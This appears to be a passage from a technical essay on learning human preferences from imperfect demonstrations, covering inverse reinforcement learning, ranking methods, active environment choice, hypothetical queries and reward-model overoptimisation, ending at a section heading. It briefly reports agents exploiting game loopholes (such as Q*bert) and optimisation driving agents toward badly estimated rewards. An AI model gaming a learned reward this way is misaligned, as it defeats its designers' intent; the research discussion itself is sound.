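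Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a sensible pair of reward function and planner needs a longer description than one that only reproduces the behaviour, because it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. For example, psychologists have found that an irrelevant number can sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The pair would have to specify how much of each bid was due to bias.

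This is the weakest step in the argument, and the paper labels the claim a conjecture. Human behaviour has causes, and the shortest description of it may well involve something like goals and imperfect reasoning. If so, the sensible pair could be about as short as any other pair, even if it is long.

Their other example doesn't have this problem. If $(p,R)$ fits the person's behavior, then so does $(-p,-R)$, which describes a person with the opposite goals who pursues them in exactly the wrong way. Flipping both signs adds only a few bits to the description. If it adds three, a prior that halves with every bit still gives the reversed pair an eighth of the weight of the original. If the original pair is correct, an agent that acts on the reversed reward does the worst thing it can.

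### Kasparov and the missing assumptions

Stuart Russell doubted that any of this matters in practice, as Armstrong recounts in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* (2023). Russell's example was a game that Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won against IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The record of the game fits perfectly with Kasparov trying to lose and repeatedly playing good moves by mistake, but nobody would take that explanation seriously.

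Armstrong agrees about Kasparov, but he has also tried to lose at chess to his young daughter, and has sometimes failed because she missed the trick he had left for her. An observer who saw only the moves might well conclude that he wanted to win. Context, such as the prize money and the opponent's age, distinguishes the two games, and somebody has to give the program both the context and its meaning.

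Inferring preferences from behaviour requires what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share such assumptions. Russell uses one when he dismisses the idea that Kasparov wanted to lose. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about preferences, so his own programme needs a way to infer preferences from behaviour. Russell's objection is still a good one against the more pessimistic readings of the theorem. The disagreement is about how much has to be assumed beyond the behaviour itself, which may not be much.

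A short assumption can be enough to identify complicated goals. Suppose one part of a robot's code scored outcomes and another part chose actions by looking up those scores. The rule "take the scores as its goals" would then recover a reward function far longer than the rule itself. Nobody has found a brain divided into two such parts.

Armstrong suggests getting the assumptions from language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about why people do things. He described two games to GPT-3 in which Kasparov made a weak queen move, one against Deep Blue for \$700,000 and the other against his young daughter. For each game, he asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The model answered yes for the first, and for the second that Kasparov probably cared more about encouraging his daughter. A reader who repeated the test got the same answers from a version that OpenAI had trained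 with human feedback, but erratic ones from the original version. Some of the assumptions may therefore have come from the people who gave the feedback.

This looks like a good answer to the Kasparov problem and a partial answer to the problem of unfamiliar states. People have written about moss, including why one shouldn't drive on it, so a language model may contain information about the far side of the bank that no recording does. Armstrong himself warns that nobody has definitions of "human" and "flourishing" that cover all future situations, and that a system would have to extend such concepts the way people would. Another reader doubted that a model trained on incomplete descriptions of people's goals would generalise that far.

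### Two ranking methods from 2019

Methods that try to outdo an amateur need normative assumptions too. They usually get them by asking how good the demonstrations were.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, asked for a ranking. Their method, T-REX, takes demonstrations in order from worst to best and trains a network $\hat r$ to give the better one of each pair a higher total reward. It minimises

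$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{(i,j)}\log\left(1+e^{\,G_i-G_j}\right)$$

where $G_i$ is the total of $\hat r$ over the states in demonstration $i$, and the sum runs over all pairs in which $j$ ranks above $i$. Each term is the negative logarithm of a Bradley–Terry probability, with total rewards as scores. In practice the network trains on thousands of short excerpts, each with the rank of the run it came from. An ordinary reinforcement learning program then looks for the policy that collects the most of the learned reward.

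Ranking recorded runs can separate what drivers wanted from what they were able to do, which the recordings alone can't. Drivers who never manage a tight corner will still take some corners more tightly than others. If those runs rank higher, the network can learn that tighter is better, and the robot can then steer more tightly than anyone in the recordings.

Brown and colleagues tested this method, T-REX, on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained game-playing programs, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. With recordings of novice human players, also ranked by true score, it beat the best human run in three of five games. In another test on the original eight games, online workers ranked the demonstrations and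 put between 63% and 88% of the pairs in the right order. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games.

The method also failed in some games. In Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and the trained agent scored 0. In Pong, the network learned to give long games more reward than won ones. In Q\*bert, the agent scored over 32,000 against a best demonstration of 800, yet the learned reward predicted true scores poorly. The agent had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the network learned what the players were trying to do.

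T-REX assumes that whatever distinguishes good runs from bad ones in the recordings will also distinguish them outside the recordings. This is reasonable for speed or steering. But none of the drivers' runs include moss, so there is no trend to extend, and the score for moss again depends on how the network happens to generalise.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for a human ranking. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and ranks the runs with less noise higher. This relies on the normative assumption that the demonstrator does better than chance, so that noise makes performance worse. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, although in Q\*bert it did so by exploiting a known loophole in the game.

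The paper also gives a sufficient condition for doing better than the demonstrations. If $R^*$ is the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one, the new policy is certain to beat the demonstrations' average when

$$J^*-J_{\text{demo}}\;>\;\Delta+\frac{2\,\max_s|R^*(s)-\hat R(s)|}{1-\gamma}$$

$J^*$ is the best achievable value, $J_{\text{demo}}$ is the average value of the demonstrations, and $\Delta$ measures how far the new policy's discounted feature totals are from those of the best policy. The demonstrator has to fall short of the best achievable value by more than the learner's errors.

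The maximum runs over all states, including those nobody has visited. If $\hat R$ is wrong by 0.1 in a single state and $\gamma=0.95$, the last term is 4, while a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted value of only 20. With a large error about moss, the guarantee would no longer hold, even if the reward were accurate everywhere else. The policy might still do well, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Checking the condition requires knowing $R^*$.

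Noise creates a further difficulty with unvisited states. Suppose there were also some moss on the near side of the bank, which the drivers had never come across. A noisy clone would stumble on to it now and then and a noise-free clone would not, so the network would learn that moss is bad, even though the drivers never chose to avoid it.

### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

Rankings are hard to obtain from people who are good at different things, such as one driver who handles slopes and another who handles narrow paths. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask instead for one number per person, an upper bound on how far that person falls short of the best possible behaviour. They then keep every reward function that respects all the bounds:

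$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})=\bigcap_{k=1}^{K}\left\{R \;:\; \max_{d}\,R\cdot d-R\cdot d^{k}\le\epsilon^{k}\right\}$$

Here $d^k$ is the visitation distribution of demonstrator $k$, $\epsilon^k$ is the declared bound, and $R\cdot d$ is the average reward per step under $d$. The maximum is over all visitation distributions possible in the environment. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which fixes their scale. For a single demonstrator with $\epsilon^k=0$, this is an ordinary feasible reward set. In the fork example, which uses its own units, if a walker takes the branch worth 2 and falls short by at most 0.5, then $x\le 2.5$.

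Every new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only stay the same or shrink. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks exactly when

$$\epsilon'<\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})}\left(\max_d R\cdot d-R\cdot d'\right)$$

where $d'$ and $\epsilon'$ belong to the newcomer. In words, some reward that has survived so far must make the newcomer look worse than their declared bound allows.

A simpler test is sufficient but not necessary for the set to shrink. If earlier demonstrators visited $|Z|$ state-action pairs and the newcomer spends a share $\alpha$ of their time elsewhere, the test is whether $\epsilon'<\alpha/|Z|$. With 100 visited pairs and 20% of the time on new ground, the bound $\epsilon'$ would have to be below 0.002 to pass. This is less strict than it looks because the rewards are also tiny, summing to 1 across all the pairs.

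One driver who could get up the bank might therefore be more informative than any number who couldn't. If she regularly crossed the moss when she could have gone round, and her declared bound was small enough, rewards with a penalty of 40 would drop out of the set.

### What the recovery guarantees cover

Kim and colleagues measure success by how badly the truly optimal behaviour $d^*$ could score under a reward that remains in the set:

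$$\text{Gap}=\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})}\left(\max_d R\cdot d-R\cdot d^{*}\right)$$

Two proven upper bounds on the gap assume that the declared skill bounds do not exclude the true reward. One applies when some weighted mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The gap is then at most the mixture's average declared bound plus the mixture's distance from $d^*$, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all state-action pairs.

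The other guarantee needs no near-optimal demonstrator or mixture. It requires that every bad reward, meaning one under which $d^*$ falls short of optimal by more than $\delta$, be ruled out by some demonstrator. Under a reward that makes $d^*$ optimal, that demonstrator's shortfall must be within $\delta$ of the declared bound, and the lead of $d^*$ over the demonstrator must be larger under the bad reward. The demonstrator's shortfall under the bad reward then exceeds the bound, which excludes that reward. If every bad reward is excluded this way, the gap is at most $\delta$, and a finite number of demonstrators can be enough. The declared bounds have to be nearly exact, because a loose bound can fail to exclude a bad reward.

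Neither guarantee covers places that no demonstrator visited. If the best policy spends 30% of its time beyond the bank and no demonstrator got there, every mixture of demonstrators is at least 0.6 away from it, on a scale where the gap can't exceed 1 anyway.

Kim and colleagues show this limit more clearly with a reward constructed for one of their proofs. It gives the same amount for every pair that any demonstrator visited and nothing for the rest. Every demonstrator is optimal under this reward, so no declared bound can exclude it. The best policy falls short under it by the share of time that policy spends on unvisited pairs, divided by $|Z|$. The gap therefore cannot close until the demonstrators have together covered everything the best policy does.

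Even a gap of zero is a limited guarantee, because a reward that is the same everywhere always stays in the set and makes all behaviour optimal, including the right behaviour. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues select the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a much worse baseline policy, such as acting at random. The baseline visits places the demonstrators avoided or never found, so the selection favours rewards that are low in those places.

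They also offer an optional penalty, which requires every state-action pair outside the joint support to fall short by a margin $\delta$. Any policy that spends a share $m$ of its time there is then suboptimal by at least $\delta m$ minus the smallest declared bound. With a large enough margin, the robot would go around the moss, but only because someone had decided in advance that unvisited places are bad. The penalty treats every absence as a sign that the demonstrators didn't want to go there, whichever of the four reasons explains it.

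### Comparisons with other estimators

Kim and colleagues prove that two standard alternatives can have a constant error even on data that makes the guarantee for their own method arbitrarily tight. One is maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes roughly Boltzmann-rational demonstrators and picks the reward that makes everyone's recorded actions most probable. In the proof, a good demonstrator almost always takes the better of two actions and has a tight bound. Several bad demonstrators always take the worse action and have a bound of 1, which rules nothing out. The bad demonstrators therefore don't affect the feasible set, but the maximum-entropy estimator pools everyone's evidence, so enough of them outweigh the good one.

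The number of bad demonstrators needed depends on the rationality parameters. If all of them are 1, two bad demonstrators are enough to make the worse action look better by half a point. If the parameter is 10 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for the bad ones, the proof requires 204 bad demonstrators. The result is correct, but it is a weaker objection for someone who already considers the bad demonstrators useless and assigns them almost no rationality.

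The counterexample for ranking has a similar weakness. It has three actions and three comparisons. A middling demonstrator beats a bad one in two of the comparisons, and the best demonstrator beats the bad one in the third. The estimator gives all the reward to the middling action. The data never compare the best demonstrator with a middling one, and adding a single such comparison makes the estimator rank the right action highest again. The feasible-set method, by contrast, is given the information that the best demonstrator is perfect.

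The experiments are more persuasive. The main one uses a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move an agent from one square to another. In one version, demonstrator number $k$ knows how to use $k$ of the portals, and in the other each demonstrator knows only one. The numbers show how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
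|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The rows in which each demonstrator uses one portal matter most for amateurs. All of these demonstrators perform poorly, yet expert behaviour is nearly optimal under the reward inferred from their pooled recordings. However, the pool covers all 20 portals and includes, for each one, a demonstrator who uses it correctly.

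Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and produced dummy calls for the others. With one demonstrator, the model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time. This rose to 75% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing. In this version, training constrains the scores only on steps in the data, so a tool no demonstrator had used would get whatever score the network happened to produce.

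### When the declared skill is wrong

All the guarantees depend on the declared bounds, and a bound that is too strict does more harm than one that is too generous. A bound that is too generous keeps the true reward in the set along with many others. At the fork, for example, declaring that the walker may fall short by up to 10 points allows every $x$ up to 12. If the bound is too strict, it can exclude the true reward. Suppose the third branch is really worth 5 and the walker avoids it because of the stile. A declared bound of 0.5 then gives $x\le 2.5$, so an agent that can climb stiles would choose a bus ride worth 3 over that branch.

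It is also hard to notice when a bound is too strict. A reward that is the same everywhere satisfies any set of bounds, so even contradictory bounds don't reveal the mistake by ruling out every reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild values and lowering them gradually while watching performance on validation data and how strongly the constraints bind. That can catch errors in familiar places. Their grid-world experiment gives all demonstrators the same bound of 0.1, whether they know one portal or twenty, and they do not test what happens when a bound is too strict.

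Even with careful estimates, an amateur's bound is hard to declare, because it compares her with the best that anyone, including the robot, could do in the environment, rather than the best she could do herself. A driver may be superb on every path she can reach and still fall far short if the far side of the bank is worth a lot. To declare her bound correctly, somebody would need to know how much she missed by never getting there, which depends on how much she would value the moss.

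## Gathering evidence about situations nobody has demonstrated

The recordings can't show how the drivers would treat the moss, but somebody could lay a ramp over the bank and watch them drive there. If a ramp costs too much, somebody could instead ask the drivers what they think of clips of a simulated robot on moss, or look at what condition other people have left the place in.

### Changing what people are able to do

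At the fork, a program needed about 4,500 visits to favour $x=-50$ over $x=-5$ by 20 to 1, because the walker had two good branches available. If a researcher closes both, the walker must take the third branch or go home, which is worth −4. A Boltzmann-rational walker would then take the third branch 27% of the time if $x=-5$ and practically never if $x=-50$, so ten visits are enough to reach 20 to 1.

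The ramp does the same for the moss. If a driver takes 20 metres of dirt to avoid 5 metres of moss, her penalty for moss is probably above 4 per metre. The researcher can then lengthen the detour until the driver crosses the moss instead. A driver with a penalty of 40 per metre would accept a detour of up to 200 metres.

A second environment also exposes rewards that fit the first only because of potential shaping. Suppose a candidate reward gives a driver 10 points for steering towards a pond and takes 10 away when she leaves it. On good tyres the gain and loss cancel, so the candidate fits her driving. On worn tyres she slides past the pond half the time. She would still gain 10 points on every attempt but lose them on only half, for an average gain of 5 points per attempt. If she doesn't start steering for the pond more often, the candidate is wrong.

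Every shaping term that survives both environments has to cancel under both sets of dynamics. A constant always does. Rolland and colleagues proved in 2022 that nothing else does if the environments satisfy a rank condition:

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,E-\gamma P_0,\;\;E-\gamma P_1\,]=2|S|-1$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and the columns of $E-\gamma P_0$ and $E-\gamma P_1$ span the shaping terms that cancel in the first and second environments, respectively. Two Boltzmann-rational policies then determine the reward up to a constant, which is enough to plan in any new dynamics. The theorem assumes the learner knows both policies exactly.

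### Two environments that are too alike

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with finite data, the rank condition can hold and still be nearly useless. Their counterexample has two states and two actions. We can picture the states as a garden, worth 1 per step, and a shed, worth 0, with a person moving between them by pressing button A or B.

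In the first environment the buttons do nothing, and her next step is in the shed with probability 0.75. In the second the probability is 0.25, except that pressing A in the shed raises it to $0.25+\beta$. Suppose the learner gets her preferences exactly backwards and concludes that the garden is worth −1.

The reversed reward fits the first environment perfectly, because a person whose buttons do nothing will press them at random regardless of her preferences. It also fits the second almost perfectly if $\beta$ is small. With $\beta=0.01$, she presses A in the shed 49.8% of the time, and somebody with the reversed reward would press it 50.2% of the time. It would take more than 70,000 presses for the evidence to favour the true reward by 20 to 1, even though the rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above 0.

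In a third environment, the garden has no exit, A keeps her in the shed and B takes her to the garden. With the true reward she would press B in the shed 79% of the time. An agent using the reversed reward presses it 4% of the time and loses about 4.81 points out of a possible 16.2. (Both figures include the bonus for randomness by which the theory models imperfect choice. The formula printed in the paper describes a slightly different third environment, where the loss would be about 1.1; 4.81 is the loss in the one described here.)

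Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle $\theta$ between the two sets of shaping terms, leaving aside the constants they share. If both demonstrators are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, its suboptimality in any new dynamics is at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the task and on how random the demonstrators are. Halving a small angle makes the bound four times worse. The constants are also unfavourable: for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators the bound grows exponentially with the effective length of the task. In a simulated grid with wind from a different direction for each of two demonstrators, learned rewards did transfer better when the wind was stronger and the two environments therefore differed more.

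Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned in a single environment transfers to dynamics close enough to the original. They limit the size of rewards, so their result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem about slight changes, which relies on arbitrarily large shaping terms.

For the moss, the key assumption is that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability. One way to guarantee this is to start some demonstrations in every state. In the park, that means putting the robot on the moss and giving a driver the controls.

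### Choosing which environments to use

Changing the road surface in a driving simulator is easy, but every demonstration takes a skilled person's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration from a fixed list. The environments share states, actions and the demonstrator's reward but differ in their dynamics and starting points. The reward is a weighted sum of known features.

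They measure how much can be learned about the weights from demonstrations in an environment by how much small changes in the weights would alter the best behaviour there. If raising the moss penalty slightly would change where a driver goes, watching her provides evidence about that penalty. If it would change nothing, no number of demonstrations in that environment will help. The combinations of weights that do affect behaviour in an environment make up its identifiable subspace, which excludes shaping terms and the rewards of unreachable states.

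The method starts with a warm-up phase, in which the learner cycles through the environments because it can't yet tell which are informative. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it enters the active phase. For each environment, it computes how much information a demonstration there would add in the directions where it has the least so far. It picks the environment with the largest gain, observes a demonstration there, updates the estimate and repeats.

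After $n$ rounds with one demonstration each, the suboptimality of the learned reward in an environment $P$ is, with high probability, at most

$$C_1\,\frac{d\,d'}{n}\;+\;C_2\,B^2 g(P)$$

Here $d$ is the number of independent directions that the listed environments can together reveal, and $d'$ is a related number that allows for noise. $C_2$ is a constant, and $C_1$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. The first term therefore falls roughly as $1/n$ and doesn't depend on how many environments are on the list, so adding a hundred redundant ones only lengthens the warm-up. The same analysis gives plain rotation a bound that grows with the length of the list.

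The second term doesn't shrink. $B$ is the largest size the weights can have, and $g(P)$ measures how much behaviour in $P$ depends on directions that no listed environment reveals, so it is zero for every environment on the list. If no listed environment gives the drivers a way on to the moss, $g(P)$ is positive for a robot that can get there, and only changing the list, such as by adding the ramp, can reduce it.

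Villin and colleagues tested the method with simulated demonstrators on tasks that included one with 100 random mazes and the same three goals in each. A version that skipped the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that rotation reached with 100. The two-phase version caught up with it after about 60. The theorem doesn't cover the version that needed only a fifth as many demonstrations as rotation, but the most likely reason that version did better than the two-phase one is that the theorem requires more warm-up than the method needs.

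The learner often chose mazes that nobody could solve. When walls block all three goals but leave the rest of the maze open, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that she has no preference among the squares she can reach.

A second experiment used small random environments, ten for learning and 1,000 new ones for testing. The numbers give the worst loss over the new environments, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations:

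| Method | Learning environments all very different | Learning environments unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Active choice helps most when some environments are near-duplicates. The last two rows fit poorly with the traditional case for IRL. A reward learned in one environment did worse in new ones than copying the demonstrator's actions, and the variety of environments made rewards transferable here.

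The demonstrators in these tests were exactly as random as the learner assumed. A wrong assumption about randomness adds error in proportion to how far the demonstrator is from optimal, and amateurs may be far from optimal. The tasks were also small enough to list every state.

### Asking about imagined situations

People can compare clips of situations they could never reach, and in theory enough comparisons would determine the rewards there. But someone has to make the clips and choose which to show. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that automates both steps.

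The program first trains a generative model, which predicts what starting situations look like and what happens after each action. The training data can come from random actions or from careful demonstrations and need no rewards. The program then searches for an imagined trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the generative model, $J$ measures how useful a person's answer would be, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. Working out the true value of an answer is intractable, so ReQueST uses four substitutes for $J$ and makes a separate query for each:

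| What the trajectory maximises | Purpose | Where the queries fell in the navigation task |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among several reward models | Get answers likely to change the predictions | Edges of the goal and the trap |
| Predicted reward | Catch bad states that the model scores as good | At first the corner beyond the goal, later the goal |
| Negative predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe states | Inside the trap |
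| Distance from earlier queries | Cover more of the space | Corners of the map |

The user labels every step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, and each label carries a fixed reward (1, −10 and 0 in the navigation task). The program retrains its reward models on the labels and makes new queries until the user is satisfied. An agent acts in the real environment only after that, planning with the generative model and the learned reward.

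In the navigation task, an agent moves around a square with a goal near the lower left and a trap near the upper right. During training it starts in the lower left corner, so it finds the goal and almost never encounters the trap. In the test it starts in the upper right. From the first demonstrations, the reward model extrapolated that going further up and to the right, toward the trap, was always good. The queries that maximised predicted reward went straight to that corner, and their labels corrected the mistake before any agent acted on it.

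ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, whose queries were limited to trajectories from the training environment, learned nothing about the trap and crashed in 75% of trials. ReQueST's agent still did not always complete the task. Plots in Leike and Reddy (2019), *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, show a success rate of roughly 60 to 80%.

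This clearly shows that an agent can learn about a state nobody has visited, but the case was easy. The user was a program that knew the true reward, and the agent had the means to construct the unfamiliar state from the start. Each state was just a pair of coordinates, so the agent could imagine the trap by writing down two numbers, and its queries could jump there directly from the start. The agent had a similar advantage in another task, where it had to classify handwritten digits from 0 to 4 after seeing only 5 to 9, because the researchers had trained the image generator on all ten digits.

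In a car-racing game without such help, where the states were images, queries that departed from the model's predictions became incomprehensible. Restricting queries to trajectories that were possible under the model worked best. The most informative queries are often about strange situations, where the images are least clear and people are least sure how to answer.

### Real people and learned simulators

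Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had to collect apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide data for the simulator, and 10 hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve to show how good each moment was. The agent ate two of the three apples on average, and the whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the falls that did occur were contractors' mistakes while exploring.

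The experiment also included a simulator trained only on recordings in which nobody fell, and the resulting agent was about as safe. This is closer to the problem of the moss than the navigation task is, since nobody had supplied examples of the bad outcome. But a person can see an edge before reaching it, and the contractors gave low scores to clips that merely approached it, so the simulator never had to show a fall.

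There is no such warning with moss. A simulator trained on the near side of the park has no data on moss and would probably fill the far side with more grass. The drivers could score those clips carefully and consistently, but their scores would reflect their preferences about grass rather than moss.

ReQueST's search for good questions is slow, and the user has to wait for it. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) have the user do the searching instead with DROPJ, the method in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. In DROPJ, a person plays inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and is free to crash. The program cuts the recordings into short segments and shows them in pairs, and the person says which is better and whether safety was the reason. A preference based on safety counts for more in training, for example by having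 a target probability of 1 instead of 0.75.

In tests with real users on car-racing games, one of them with potholes and other traffic, this way of producing clips took much less computation than the others. The safety reasons could make the deployed agent safer, but sometimes made it perform worse.

DROPJ has a drawback for amateurs that ReQueST doesn't. A driver who can't drive up the real bank can't drive up an accurate simulation of it either, and she will look for trouble only where she expects it. ReQueST searches for situations where the reward model is uncertain or suspiciously confident, which may include some she would never think to try.

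A system can also describe a situation in words instead of showing a picture. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) presents CLIPR, a method for household tasks such as cooking and putting things away. A language model receives written scenarios, each with a request and some possible actions but no correct answer. It questions the user until it judges that it has learned enough or reaches a fixed number of messages, then writes the user's preferences down as rules.

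Asking a driver whether the robot may cross moss takes one sentence and no simulator. But the question leaves out most of what a clip would show, such as how deep the wheels sink and whether the moss springs back. The driver answers based on whatever moss she imagines, and the robot has to decide whether the thing in front of it is what she meant. Someone also has to think of moss before anyone can ask about it. Even a clear answer is useful only if it expresses a preference she would stand by.

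### Reading preferences from the state of the world

The places people live in contain evidence of what they want, including preferences they would never think to mention. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who asks a robot to go to a purple door but doesn't mention the vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about the vase and half of her convenient routes ran through it, its chance of surviving ten trips would be about 1 in 1,000, so she probably went around it on purpose.

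We can infer people's preferences from anything that takes effort to bring about or maintain. As Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a dusty vase would reveal little, because vases get dusty under almost any preferences.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), is IRL from a single state. It treats the state $s_0$ that the robot finds on arrival as the end of a demonstration whose earlier steps are missing, and adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led there:

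$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts ending in }s_0}p(\text{past}\mid\theta)$$

The algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ that define Alice's reward to make $s_0$ as probable as possible, assuming she is Boltzmann-rational. The robot then maximises a mixture of the inferred reward and the one it was given.

RLSP kept the vase intact in a simulated room. It also learned to pick apples after finding some in a basket, and to put a battery into a toy train after finding the train running and one battery gone. Simple rules that penalise change failed at both tasks because they treat every change as damage. However, Shah and colleagues gave the algorithm a full model of how each small world worked and a list of relevant features. Without such a model, a robot can't infer whether people put the apples in the basket or the apples fell there.

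The method failed when the vase stood far from Alice's route. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm gave it a weight near zero and the robot broke it. Robots following the rules against change, which need no evidence about vases, left it intact. When the researchers withheld Alice's starting position, the robot correctly avoided the vase, but it did so because the algorithm now accounted for trips she had never made, from possible starting positions where the shortest route ran through the vase.

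Like the distant vase, the undisturbed moss beyond the bank is weak evidence of what people want. It could have lain there for decades simply because nobody who drives a robot can reach it. A fence round it, or a path that bends to avoid it, would be much better evidence, since somebody took the trouble to build it. That person was presumably a park keeper and not one of the drivers. An agent can therefore learn from the state of a place about situations its own demonstrators never reached, provided that other people did reach them and their wishes are relevant.

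People did nothing to bring about some of the things they care about most. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but didn't put there. RLSP would not infer that preference from the air, because the air would contain oxygen whatever people wanted. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots, but one that may matter for more capable systems.

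## How optimisation takes an agent beyond its reward data

Evidence about what people want will cover some situations better than others, however carefully designers gather it. An agent that acts on reward estimates based on this evidence tends to end up in the poorly covered situations. It picks whatever has the highest estimated reward, and where data are sparse, an estimate is often high only because of a large error.

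### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose the robot can choose among 200 routes whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half run over ground the drivers knew well, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 0.3. The other half run over unfamiliar ground, where the errors have a standard deviation of 2. On average, the familiar route with the highest estimate has an estimated value of 2.6 and a true value of 2.4. The unfamiliar route with the highest estimate has an estimated value of 5.6 and a true value of 1.1. If the robot picks the route with the highest estimate overall, it will take an unfamiliar route more than 99% of the time. On average, it will get less than half the value it would have got from the familiar route with the highest estimate, even though unfamiliar routes are no worse on average than familiar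 ones.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula behind these figures. If an estimate $\hat X$ is the true value $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both are normal with mean 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

The robot can expect to receive 92% of the estimated value in familiar situations and 20% in unfamiliar ones. It could reduce its estimates accordingly if it had a measure of how reliable each one was, but an ordinary reward model outputs a single number with no margin of error.

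Under this formula, a higher estimate still means a higher true value on average, so a robot gains by comparing more unfamiliar routes, though less than it expects. Extra search does harm only if the errors are worst where the estimates are highest. Suppose now that one route in 1,000 crosses something unfamiliar, like moss, and all the others are familiar. The reward model happens to give every such route an estimated value of 6, when its true value is −10.

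| Routes compared | Average estimated value of the chosen route | Average true value of the chosen route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | −5.2 |

A robot that compares 30 routes rarely finds a bad one. If it compares 1,000, it finds at least one bad route 63% of the time, and whenever it does, it takes a bad route. The estimated value of the chosen route keeps rising as the robot compares more routes, so its own figures don't reveal the problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, capable pursuit of a fixed, slightly wrong objective ends in catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. The first row of the table shows the random robot.

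Optimisation also moves the robot away from its data for a geometric reason. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) describes the set of possible visitation distributions as a many-sided solid whose corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in the same state. Because a policy's value is a weighted sum over its visitation distribution, some corner always has the highest value. Human data usually come from inside the solid, because people differ and make mistakes. As the robot optimises, it moves towards a corner, where it never takes most of the actions in the data and may rely heavily on a few that people rarely took.

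### The rise and fall of true reward

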